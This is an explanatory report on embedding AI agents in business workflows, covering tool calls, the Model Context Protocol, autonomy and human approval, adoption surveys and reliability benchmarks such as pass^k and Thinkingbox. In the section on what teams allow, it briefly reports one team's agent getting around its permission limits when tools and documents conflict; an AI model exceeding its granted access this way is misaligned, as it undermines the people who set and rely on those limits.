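# From chatbots to multimodal agents in business workflows: reliability, permissions, oversight and accountability

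## What separates a chatbot from an agent built into business systems

A chatbot answers a person's messages and leaves it to the person to act on the answers. An agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using other software as tools. Businesses mostly began with chatbots. An employee opened a separate window, pasted in a question or a document, read the reply and returned to work in another program. Many firms now connect language models to their own mailboxes, accounts and customer records. An agent that can change the records it reaches through such connections is an embedded agent.

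When a chatbot makes a mistake, the reader sees the wrong text and can decide whether to believe it, but an agent built into business systems can put a wrong entry in the accounts before anyone has read it. Questions about reliability, permissions, oversight and responsibility are therefore more serious for agents than for chatbots.

Writers disagree about what "agent" means. Some reserve the word for software that plans its own work from start to finish, while others apply it to almost any language model with tools. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition.

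### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Because its only output is text, a model that isn't connected to other systems can write a convincing sentence about paying a supplier but cannot make the payment.

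A tool call closes that gap. It is a structured request by the model for other software to do something, such as look up or change a record. Engineers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model produces a request in a set format instead of an ordinary reply. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol's documentation page *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its example. The request contains the tool's name, `get_weather`, and one input, "New York", and the result gives 72°F and partly cloudy skies. A request to replace a supplier's bank account number could be a similarly short piece of text in the same form.

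When a tool call fails, the result can include the reason, such as a departure date in the past. The model can then correct the input and try again.

An agent repeats this exchange in a loop. The model reads the situation and chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Anthropic sells such models and draws on work with its own customers, but its description is modest and easy to check against the software. The loop stops when the task is complete or when it reaches a limit that the engineers set, such as a maximum number of rounds. Engineers can also build in checkpoints where the agent waits for a person.

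### Connectors, memory and who picks the next step

A connector is software that lets a model use an outside system, such as an accounting package or a calendar. Developers used to write one for every pairing of model and system. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented a common format to replace these one-off connections, and the protocol, known as MCP, has since become the usual standard. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic gave MCP last year to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation. The project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, but this figure does not measure how many firms use MCP or how many working agents they have.

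The Model Context Protocol divides the work between three pieces of software. A server makes the accounting package's tools available, and a client maintains the connection to that server. The host is the application that contains the clients, and according to the protocol's description of its design, it controls permissions and enforces consent. A firm that wants a person to confirm certain actions would therefore normally build that step into the host, although a server can also ask for confirmation.

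Memory is information that the surrounding software stores and later supplies to the model. The model itself keeps no record of, for example, an invoice it processed yesterday. TechTarget's *Beyond the chatbot*, a guest post by a team lead at the consultancy Accenture, points out that business processes can run for hours or days, so an agent has to store its results, decisions and errors. In an example from MCP's documentation, a server creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model must repeat in every later call. If the model repeats the wrong identifier, the next item can go into the wrong basket.

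A workflow is a repeatable series of steps by which a firm completes one kind of work, such as paying suppliers. When a language model is used in a fixed workflow, engineers write the order of the steps into code and the model does the work within each step. In open-ended planning, the model also chooses the steps. This suits jobs where nobody can predict how many steps are needed, but it makes it harder to foresee which steps the model will take.

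*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in live or pilot use, 16 of which used fixed workflows. The interviews took place in 2025 and relied on the researchers' own contacts, so this figure is not an estimate for businesses in general. One of the systems prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and then identifying risks, always in that order. The model can make choices only within each task. Anthropic's article reserves "agent" for systems that do open-ended planning, and many of these systems would not qualify. A wider definition that includes them is more useful here, because a payment leaves the bank whether the model planned it or made it at the end of a fixed sequence.

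### Three changes that can happen separately

The move from chatbot to embedded agent usually combines three changes. The software starts to act rather than only answer, it moves inside the firm's systems, and it accepts other kinds of input besides text. Software that takes in or produces more than text, such as images, scanned documents or speech, is called multimodal. A firm can make any of these changes without the others, although people tend to describe them as a single step.

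A company chatbot that searches internal documents before it replies is inside the firm's systems but cannot act. A guest post on TechTarget compares such systems to reference librarians. One agent in Pan and colleagues' interviews goes further and investigates faults in live computer systems, but only to write bug reports for engineers. It can read production systems but cannot alter them.

Programming agents often act without access to the firm's live records. Several of the interviewed teams let an agent write and run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and put automatic checks between the sandbox and the systems that customers use. The agent does change files, but the damage from a bad change stays in the sandbox as long as the sandbox stays sealed.

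Multimodal input doesn't require either of the other changes. A chatbot that accepts a photograph of an invoice can read out the total without any connection to the accounts. An agent can also take actions with serious consequences using text alone. In a comment published with MCP's July release, the database company Supabase says its tools should confirm with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

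Distinguishing between the changes is useful when something goes wrong, because the remedies differ. Better scanning helps with a misread digit, but not with an agent that has access to records it never needed.

### One invoice, handled two ways

Suppose a manufacturer receives an email that appears to come from a supplier it has used for years. The attachment is a scanned invoice for pump parts, with a purchase order number (the manufacturer's reference for its order) and new bank details. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be impersonating it, and the manufacturer cannot tell which from the scan alone.

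With a chatbot, the clerk uploads the scan and gets a summary of the supplier, the amount, the order and the new bank details. The clerk does the rest manually, opening the accounting system, finding the order, comparing the figures and seeing that the account number on file is different. The clerk can then call the supplier on the phone number the firm already has. Gestisoft, which has a commercial interest in replacing this routine, describes the usual sequence as one person entering the invoice and another reviewing it, followed by approval and posting to the accounts.

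An embedded agent could do the whole job itself:

| Step | Changes a record? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the email and scan from the mailbox | No | No |
| 2. Read the supplier, amount, order number and bank details | No | No |
| 3. Find the supplier and purchase order, and compare them with the invoice | No | No |
| 4. Enter the invoice in the accounts | Yes, adds an entry | Usually not; staff can correct it |
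| 5. Replace the bank details in the supplier record | Yes, overwrites | Not if the system keeps the old details, but later payments use the new ones until someone notices |
| 6. Schedule the payment | Yes, adds an instruction | Not until the payment date |
| 7. The bank sends the money | Yes | Yes; recovery may depend on the recipient and other banks |

Step 7 follows from step 6 when the date arrives, without further action by the agent or anyone else, so the time for easy correction runs out.

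Steps 4 to 6 have side effects, which are lasting changes to a system, whether or not anyone intended them. MCP has a basic vocabulary for these, which a March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains. A server can label a tool as read-only or not, destructive or merely additive, safe or unsafe to repeat with the same inputs, and confined to its own closed domain or able to reach outside it. A tool without labels counts as risky on all four. The labels are only hints, so a server can falsely mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, and the post recommends stronger controls wherever a company needs a guarantee.

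The labels fit the invoice example only roughly. Replacing the bank details is destructive in this sense because the new number overwrites the old one. Scheduling a payment only adds an instruction, but it leads to the one result in the table that is hard to undo. It may also be unsafe to repeat, because if the payment tool times out and the agent tries again, the supplier could receive the money twice.

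Products on the market are more cautious than this example. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in its Business Central accounting software that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor and drafts a purchase document for review. The agent runs as a user with limited access, as Microsoft explains elsewhere, and the firm using it chooses which steps to include. The sequence ends with an unposted invoice, according to Invoice Data Extraction's *Business Central Payables Agent Guide*, whose publisher has its own interest in the product's limits. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* says that any new vendor the agent creates is blocked until a responsible person releases it. That block would not apply in the example, because the supplier is already on file.

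### The check that came with the retyping

A model without tools can only list steps, and the user has to carry them out. As Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". Granados, who works for the software company WSO2, counts the resulting coordination and verification as lost time, and is probably right in the case of a clerk with forty invoices to enter.

The retyping was also a safeguard, because nothing the chatbot produced could reach the accounts until a person typed it in. The clerk could notice an unfamiliar account number, or remember that this supplier never sends scans. This check was not very dependable, since a tired clerk can copy a wrong number as easily as a right one. But nobody had to design it, and it covered every change, including those nobody had thought of as risky.

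An embedded agent removes that check from steps 4, 5 and 6, and the firm has to decide whether to replace it. Ways to do this already exist. MCP's documentation recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and the July version lets a tool pause mid-call to ask for confirmation. In Microsoft's product, whether a supervisor reviews the suggested invoice details depends on the settings and on the agent's confidence in its suggestions. Microsoft's set-up guide also describes an arrangement in which employees see invoices first and can check them for fraud.

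Each of these covers only the steps someone chose to cover. Suppose the manufacturer requires a manager's approval for payments but lets the agent update supplier records without approval. If the agent changes a supplier's account number at step 5, the manager who reviews the payment at step 6 will find the right supplier, the right amount, a matching purchase order and an account number that matches the changed record.

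## How much autonomy businesses give their agents

An agent's autonomy is the range of actions it takes without a person deciding on them. A manufacturer sets that range when it requires approval for payments but lets its agent change supplier records. The agent can then overwrite a bank account number on its own, but it can't schedule a payment without approval. A general instruction such as "deal with the supplier invoices" doesn't count as deciding, because the person who gives it has chosen a goal and left the account numbers to the agent.

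Autonomy differs from capability, which is what a system could do if nobody restricted it. The same language model can have wide autonomy in one firm and almost none in another. A model that could plan a month's payments has no autonomy over payments while it can only chat with users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's products, similarly treats autonomy as a feature of each deployment that depends on the model, the user's supervision and the design of the product. On this view, a firm that switches to a better model gives its agent more autonomy only if it also lets the agent do more unsupervised.

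Autonomy also differs from automation by fixed rules. Accounting software can pay an invoice whenever the amount is within 2% of the purchase order. Nobody looks at the individual payment, but whoever wrote the rule decided in advance which invoices to pay, and anyone who reads the rule can predict the result. If a language model does the same job, the model decides what to do with an invoice that has a smudged total or a handwritten note about a price change, because nobody has decided in advance.

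### A fixed order with open steps

Many real systems combine a fixed workflow with steps left to a language model. For example, a pipeline might have 20 steps in a set order, with a model deciding how to do each one. Pan and colleagues describe pipelines with more than 20 subtasks among the systems they studied.

Under the definition above, the pipeline's autonomy depends on what each step can change. If 19 of the steps only read, compare and summarise, and one decides whether new bank details replace the old ones, the pipeline has autonomy over supplier records because of that one step. Engineers could remove that autonomy with a rule that sends every changed account number to a clerk, and the model would still do the other 19 steps. This definition is more useful than two alternatives. If autonomy meant planning, the pipeline would have none, because the model cannot add a step, skip a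 check or change the order. If it meant the number of steps between human interventions, the pipeline would have a great deal.

The steps also use each other's outputs. The payment step might be ordinary code that pays whatever total the model extracted from the scan in an earlier step, so the model in effect chooses the amount even though it never calls the payment tool. To find out how much autonomy the pipeline has, a firm has to trace each output to the action it affects.

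The fixed order still restricts the model. It prevents the pipeline from paying an invoice before looking for the purchase order, which an open-ended agent with the same tools could do. The pipeline has less autonomy than that agent but more than a pipeline made entirely of rules.

The range of actions an agent is permitted to take is hard to measure, so researchers usually count something easier, such as steps, minutes or approvals. Any of these can increase while the range stays the same.

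### What teams with live agents allow

The most detailed account of current practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who between April and November 2025 conducted 20 interviews and an online survey of people who build agents. Most of the systems covered in the interviews used fixed workflows. The survey received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. The researchers call these 86 systems "deployed", although a pilot may be some way from routine use. Six of the 20 systems in the interviews were also pilots.

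Of the deployed systems in the survey, 68% run for at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run for fewer than 5. The number of steps rose when the researchers included prototypes and research systems, and some systems had no explicit limit. Interviewees gave three reasons for stopping early: the problems are difficult, the model's plans are unpredictable, and long runs take time.

How much a limit of 10 steps restricts an agent depends on what the steps are. The agent in the invoice example needs only six to get from the mailbox to a scheduled payment, and one of them replaces the supplier's bank details. Even if nobody checked its work until it had finished, it would still count among the 68% within the limit.

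Some teams also directly restrict which actions their agents can take. Pan and colleagues found that six of the teams they interviewed give their agents read-only access and three use sandboxes. One team wrote its own simplified interface, known as a wrapper, around its production tools. The agent can call only the functions in the wrapper and cannot see how the tools behind it work. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reports that the agent can get around these limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

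The researchers were puzzled that teams were using agents even though practitioners most often ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest difficulty. These restrictions help explain why, since teams had mostly narrowed the agents' jobs so that a mistake would do less damage. Systems that serve outside customers tend to have especially tight limits, such as compulsory approval at critical steps and searches confined to chosen collections of documents.

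Businesses also restrict agents by choosing who uses them. In the survey, 52% of the deployed systems mainly serve employees, 40% outside customers, and 8% other software. Several interviewees said they release agents to colleagues first because mistakes do less harm there and someone who knows the work is close by. However, 15 of the 20 systems in the interviews serve outside business customers, so the survey and the interviews describe rather different groups.

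Most of these agents also have time to wait for a person. Two thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 systems in the interviews can work in the background. Voice agents are an exception because they have to keep up with a conversation, so a supervisor can hardly approve each sentence. They are also not typical. Among deployed systems with survey data on inputs, 93% accept text and far fewer handle images or video. Interviewees said they often postpone other kinds of input until the text version is reliable. The findings about step limits therefore come mainly from agents that read text.

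People do most of the checking. Of the deployed systems, 74% use human evaluation, 52% use another language model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules (teams could choose more than one). In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with known correct answers. They relied instead on comparing versions in live use, user feedback and monitoring. Benchmarks are hard to build for some kinds of work. For example, the team whose agent prepares insurance requests may learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late.

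The 74% figure covers human evaluation, which includes experts checking sample answers during development as well as engineers approving each proposed action. It is therefore not the share of agent actions that a person approves. Some teams have a judge model score every response, then send experts the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. Most high-scoring responses reach the user without expert review.

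The percentages are rough. All the survey questions were optional, and only 111 of the 306 respondents disclosed what stage their system had reached. The figure for steps comes from 60 answers and the figure for evaluation from 31. Even random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 12 and 15 percentage points. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through agent-building events, an online course, professional networks and social media. The teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. The main results also exclude developers whose agents never reached a pilot.

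Both the interviews and the survey indicate that teams tightly limit their agents' autonomy, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both drew on the researchers' own contacts.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic's study, by contrast, uses records of what people did rather than their answers to questions, but much of it concerns a single product, the programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic earns money when people use its agents more, which is a reason to examine the study's interpretation separately from its measurements.

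A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the user base had doubled, changing the mix of sessions, and because people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

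Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump at each release. This argument has some force, because the chart's seven-day averages would blur a jump but not hide it for months. It suggests that users' habits changed as well as the models, but it doesn't show that even longer runs would have gone well.

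The other argument is weaker. Anthropic points to an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a recent model at the time, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a success rate of 50%. METR's figure is the time a human would need, while Anthropic's 45 minutes is the time the software ran. A fast model might do five hours of human work in much less than 45 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them.

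Claude Code users can approve each action or turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise agents. New users check every action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

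A less reassuring interpretation is that experienced users supervise less, and interruptions rise for other reasons. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also required approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may be people changing a setting they had never wanted. A user who is asked about each action can refuse at the prompt, but someone with auto-approval has to interrupt, so the same objection counts as an interruption only after the user switches to auto-approval.

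The reasons for interrupting fit both readings. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

The figures also have a selection problem. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The rise in interruptions is good evidence that they had not all stopped watching, but it doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments or whether approving each action would have caught more mistakes.

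Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers who connect its models to their own software. About 73% appeared to involve a person, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

Claude made these classifications, and when Anthropic's researchers checked some by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The classifications may also miss some human reviews, because Anthropic cannot see those that take place later in a customer's own system. Because the 0.8% is a share of individual calls, an invoice agent that makes 200 harmless lookups for every payment would have an even lower share, even though it sends money out of the bank.

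Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, so letting it run unsupervised is less risky. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take considerable effort, and people there may not shift, as programmers have, from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them.

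Use has since spread beyond programming. Collab365's *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026) reports that over 90% of the use of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, was for tasks other than software development. Examples included reconciling spending and turning folders of contracts into lists of renewal dates. A later Anthropic study builds on the autonomy research with about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. But these sessions again come from Claude Code, and the study mainly examines whether people without coding experience can direct the agent.

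The approval figures already describe an older version of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would no longer ask the user about each action and an automated check would allow or block it instead. An October update extends the change to most of Anthropic's Claude apps on those plans, while companies on the Enterprise plan still have to opt in. This increases autonomy as the term is used here, because a person no longer decides, even if the automated check turns out to be stricter than the people it replaces. According to the same post, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

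### How many businesses use agents

Neither study can show how common agents are, because both covered only people who already build or use them. Estimates from surveys of businesses in general range from 6% to 86%, depending on the question and who answers it.

In a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were "scaling" agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries between May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

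The 40% refers to large organisations that are scaling agents in at least one business function. About 20% of all respondents say their organisation is scaling them across the enterprise, compared with 47% for chatbots. The share does not exceed 12% in any single function, the figure for IT. These figures are compatible because a company scaling agents in IT and another scaling them in marketing both count towards the 40%.

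How each study defines "in production" matters as much. Tinkoff and colleagues count scaling separately from piloting and experimenting, while Pan and colleagues count pilots and production together. If McKinsey also included pilots, its figure for large organisations would rise from 40% to more than half.

The meaning of "agent" also varies between sources. McKinsey asked about systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Taken literally, that definition would exclude many of the fixed workflows in Pan and colleagues' interviews. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Respondents may ignore such distinctions and count whatever their software supplier calls an agent.

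The US Census Bureau surveys a far larger sample every two weeks, but it asks whether businesses have recently used AI of any kind and doesn't count agents separately. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% for the period ending 3 May. If businesses answered accurately, the share of US firms with agents must be lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, some of them Census Bureau economists, reports that 66% of the firms using AI use it only to assist with tasks people already do. Some 117,000 businesses responded, about 10% of those approached.

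This is more consistent with McKinsey's 40% than it appears, because a count of firms gives little weight to large employers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment, according to TechInformed, which draws on Federal Reserve tables. When the Census researchers weight each firm by its number of employees in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%.

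Firm size cannot explain most of the much wider gap between the 18% of firms and another estimate of 78% weighted by employment, though TechInformed attributes the gap to it. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the 18% only to 32%. Most of the remaining difference must come from who answered and what they were asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows how much the choice of respondent can matter. About 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of 2025, but about 41% of individuals in a separate survey that November said they used generative AI for work.

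A change of wording seems to have had a similar effect. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer with an agent in its accounts department could truthfully have answered no to the old question. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share had slipped to 11%. The 32% comes from the new question, in a period that began in November 2025.

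Agents built into other software, such as an accounting package, are also harder to count than chatbots in a separate window. EIG (2026), a US policy research group, warns that employees may not realise that their specialised software contains AI, and will then answer no when asked whether they use it.

Small businesses can use AI widely without giving it much autonomy. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the owners Goldman Sachs surveyed use AI, but only 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations. All of these owners had been through a Goldman Sachs business programme, so their firms aren't typical. A survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, reported in MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, comes closer to measuring autonomy. It found that 64% of small-business workers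 who use AI do so mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and 6% use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

| Respondents | What counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business owners from a Goldman Sachs programme | Any use of AI | 86% | The Tribune |
| The same owners | AI fully integrated into core operations | 15% | The Tribune |
| US workers | Generative AI used for work | 41% | Allen |
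| Organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| All organisations in the same survey | Scaling agents across the organisation | About 20% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| All organisations in the same survey | Scaling agents in IT | 12% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| US firms | AI used in any business function | 19.8% | Digital Watch |
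| Small-business workers who use AI | Automating workflows with minimal human involvement | 6% | MH&L News |

None of these figures shows how many firms have tried an agent and withdrawn it.

Businesses' forecasts about AI have a mixed record so far. The Federal Reserve reports that in early 2025 about 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. Respondents to the Census researchers' survey now expect use to reach about 22% by autumn 2026. Businesses have been less accurate in predicting how AI will affect them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

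## Reliability in repeated tests

Reliability is correct behaviour over repeated use in stated conditions. An invoice agent can be reliable on clean scans from suppliers already on file and unreliable on phone photographs of crumpled paper, so "95% reliable" means little without a description of the invoices tested.

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, so one success is enough to prove it. An agent that once matched an invoice to three partial deliveries has the capability, but the accounts department also needs to know how often it will succeed on the next fifty. Average accuracy, the share of all attempts that succeed, is closer to what the department needs, but it doesn't show whether the agent keeps failing on the same invoices or could fail on any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the usual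 practice of ranking agents by average accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues take their account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat it as several properties. Consistency means that the same task gives the same result each time. Robustness means that the agent copes when a tool times out or a date is in a different format. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety, which they define narrowly, means that a failure does limited damage. Repeated tests mostly measure consistency, which is not enough for reliability, because an agent that always fails a task is as consistent on their scale as one that always passes it.

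### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, again averaged over tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level and pass^k falls or stays level.

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where software can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent must handle the same kind of refund correctly for one customer after another.

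Suppose an agent tries each task n times and succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by working out what fraction of all possible sets of k attempts contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The estimate for pass@k uses the sets that contain only failures:

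pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56% for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because a lucky run raises the square more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

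Suppose agent A has a 70% chance of success each time it tries any task, while agent B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 99.8% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 17% | 70% |

A's pass^5 is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times. B's stays at 70% however many attempts it makes.

A firm can route work around B's failures. If testing shows that B fails only on invoices that cover several purchase orders, the firm can send those to a clerk and let B process the rest. A is as likely to fail on a one-line invoice as on a complicated one, so the firm cannot tell which invoices to send to the clerk. It must check all of A's work or accept that about three results in ten will be wrong.

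B's advantage depends on sorting the work so that B receives only tasks it can do. Pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task, whereas an accounts department mostly handles different invoices. If each agent receives five tasks picked at random, both have a 17% chance of completing all five, because each task B receives has a 30% chance of being one it cannot do.

A is the better choice where results are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. An engineer can let it write a program five times and keep a version that passes the tests. The same method would be dangerous for payments, since a failed attempt may already have changed a supplier's record or sent money to the wrong account.

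### From τ-bench to Thinkingbox

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, built a test of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy that, for example, limits exchanging an item more than once, and software compares the final database with the one correct result. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 61% of the retail tasks in single attempts but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so even in 2024 the failures were concentrated in some tasks.

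Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the method. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks and mentions later additions for banking and voice. It also measures consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@1. For five attempts, this ratio would be 1 for agent B and 0.24 for agent A. *CAST* (2026) applies pass^k to τ-bench and to a variant with more diverse simulated users.

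Li, Ko and colleagues published Thinkingbox, the largest of these tests of business work, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* in August 2026 and have since revised it. Most of them work at Microsoft, and the others are from three US universities. Microsoft sells business agents and hosts most of the tested models on its cloud. It also presents Thinkingbox as a way to train agents, and reports that this training raised one small model's pass@1 from 51.70% to 60.78%. Microsoft therefore has some interest in showing that agents need improvement.

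Thinkingbox contains 507 tasks in online retail, travel bookings, car insurance, internal IT support at an online bank, and IT and personnel support at a consultancy. Each attempt starts with a fresh set of fictional records. A simulated customer or employee makes a request, often omitting details that the agent must ask for. The agent reads the firm's policy, looks up records and makes changes through tools that use the Model Context Protocol. When the conversation ends, software compares the final records with the required result. The attempt fails if a value is wrong, a required change is missing or the agent made an unnecessary change. In 30 tasks the final message must also meet a requirement, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel.

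Every model tries every task 20 times, making 10,140 attempts. Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), falls much further, from 57.37% to 17.60%. The figures for the strongest model in the paper's abstract, 65.36% and 25.25%, are for GPT-5.4, which Opus 5 beats in the revised results.

The two pass^20 figures are not quite comparable. When k equals the number of attempts, Yao and colleagues' estimator is the share of tasks that an agent passes every time. Li and colleagues raise each task's success rate to the 20th power, because the stricter estimator gives zero for any task with even one failure and cannot separate the weaker models. Under their method, a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts adds 0.36 to the total before averaging. Kimi-K3's 17.60% includes such partial credit, and its strict score is 13.4%.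 Opus 5's 47.53% equals its strict score, which suggests that the published table mixes the two methods. The gap between the models is about 34 percentage points on strict scores, compared with 30 in the published figures.

Counts of tasks avoid the problem:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Tasks passed in some attempts | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
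| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5's failures are concentrated on particular tasks, as agent B's are. It passed 241 of the 507 tasks on every attempt. If it had an independent 66.5% chance of passing each attempt at every task, its pass^20 would be 0.03%, and it would most likely have passed none of the tasks every time. On 347 tasks (about 68%), it either always succeeded or always failed. On the other 160, it behaved more like agent A, succeeding in about 60% of attempts. Kimi-K3 always succeeded or always failed on only 99 tasks, so it is much closer to agent A overall.

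To make use of Opus 5's consistency, a firm would have to test which of its own tasks belonged to which group. Even 20 successes in a row would be limited evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing such a run. At that failure rate, a firm that handles 400 similar invoices a month would have about 56 failures, and it might learn of them only when suppliers complained.

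Average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between these models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are so close on pass@1 that the difference could easily be chance, yet Opus 5 passes every attempt on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra is seven percentage points behind GPT-5.4 on pass@1 but passes every attempt on 231 tasks, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. It also fails every attempt on 147 tasks, more than three times as many as GPT-5.4. Astra suits a firm that can send the tasks it always fails elsewhere, while GPT-5.4 suits one that can check each result and try again.

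The cost ranking changes in a similar way. Li and colleagues estimate model fees of about $0.13 per successful attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.48 for Opus 5. When they divide the whole cost of the test by the number of tasks passed every time, GPT-5.4 is cheapest at $6.80 per task, followed by Astra at $7.45. These figures exclude the cost of correcting failed attempts, which could easily be the largest part in accounts work.

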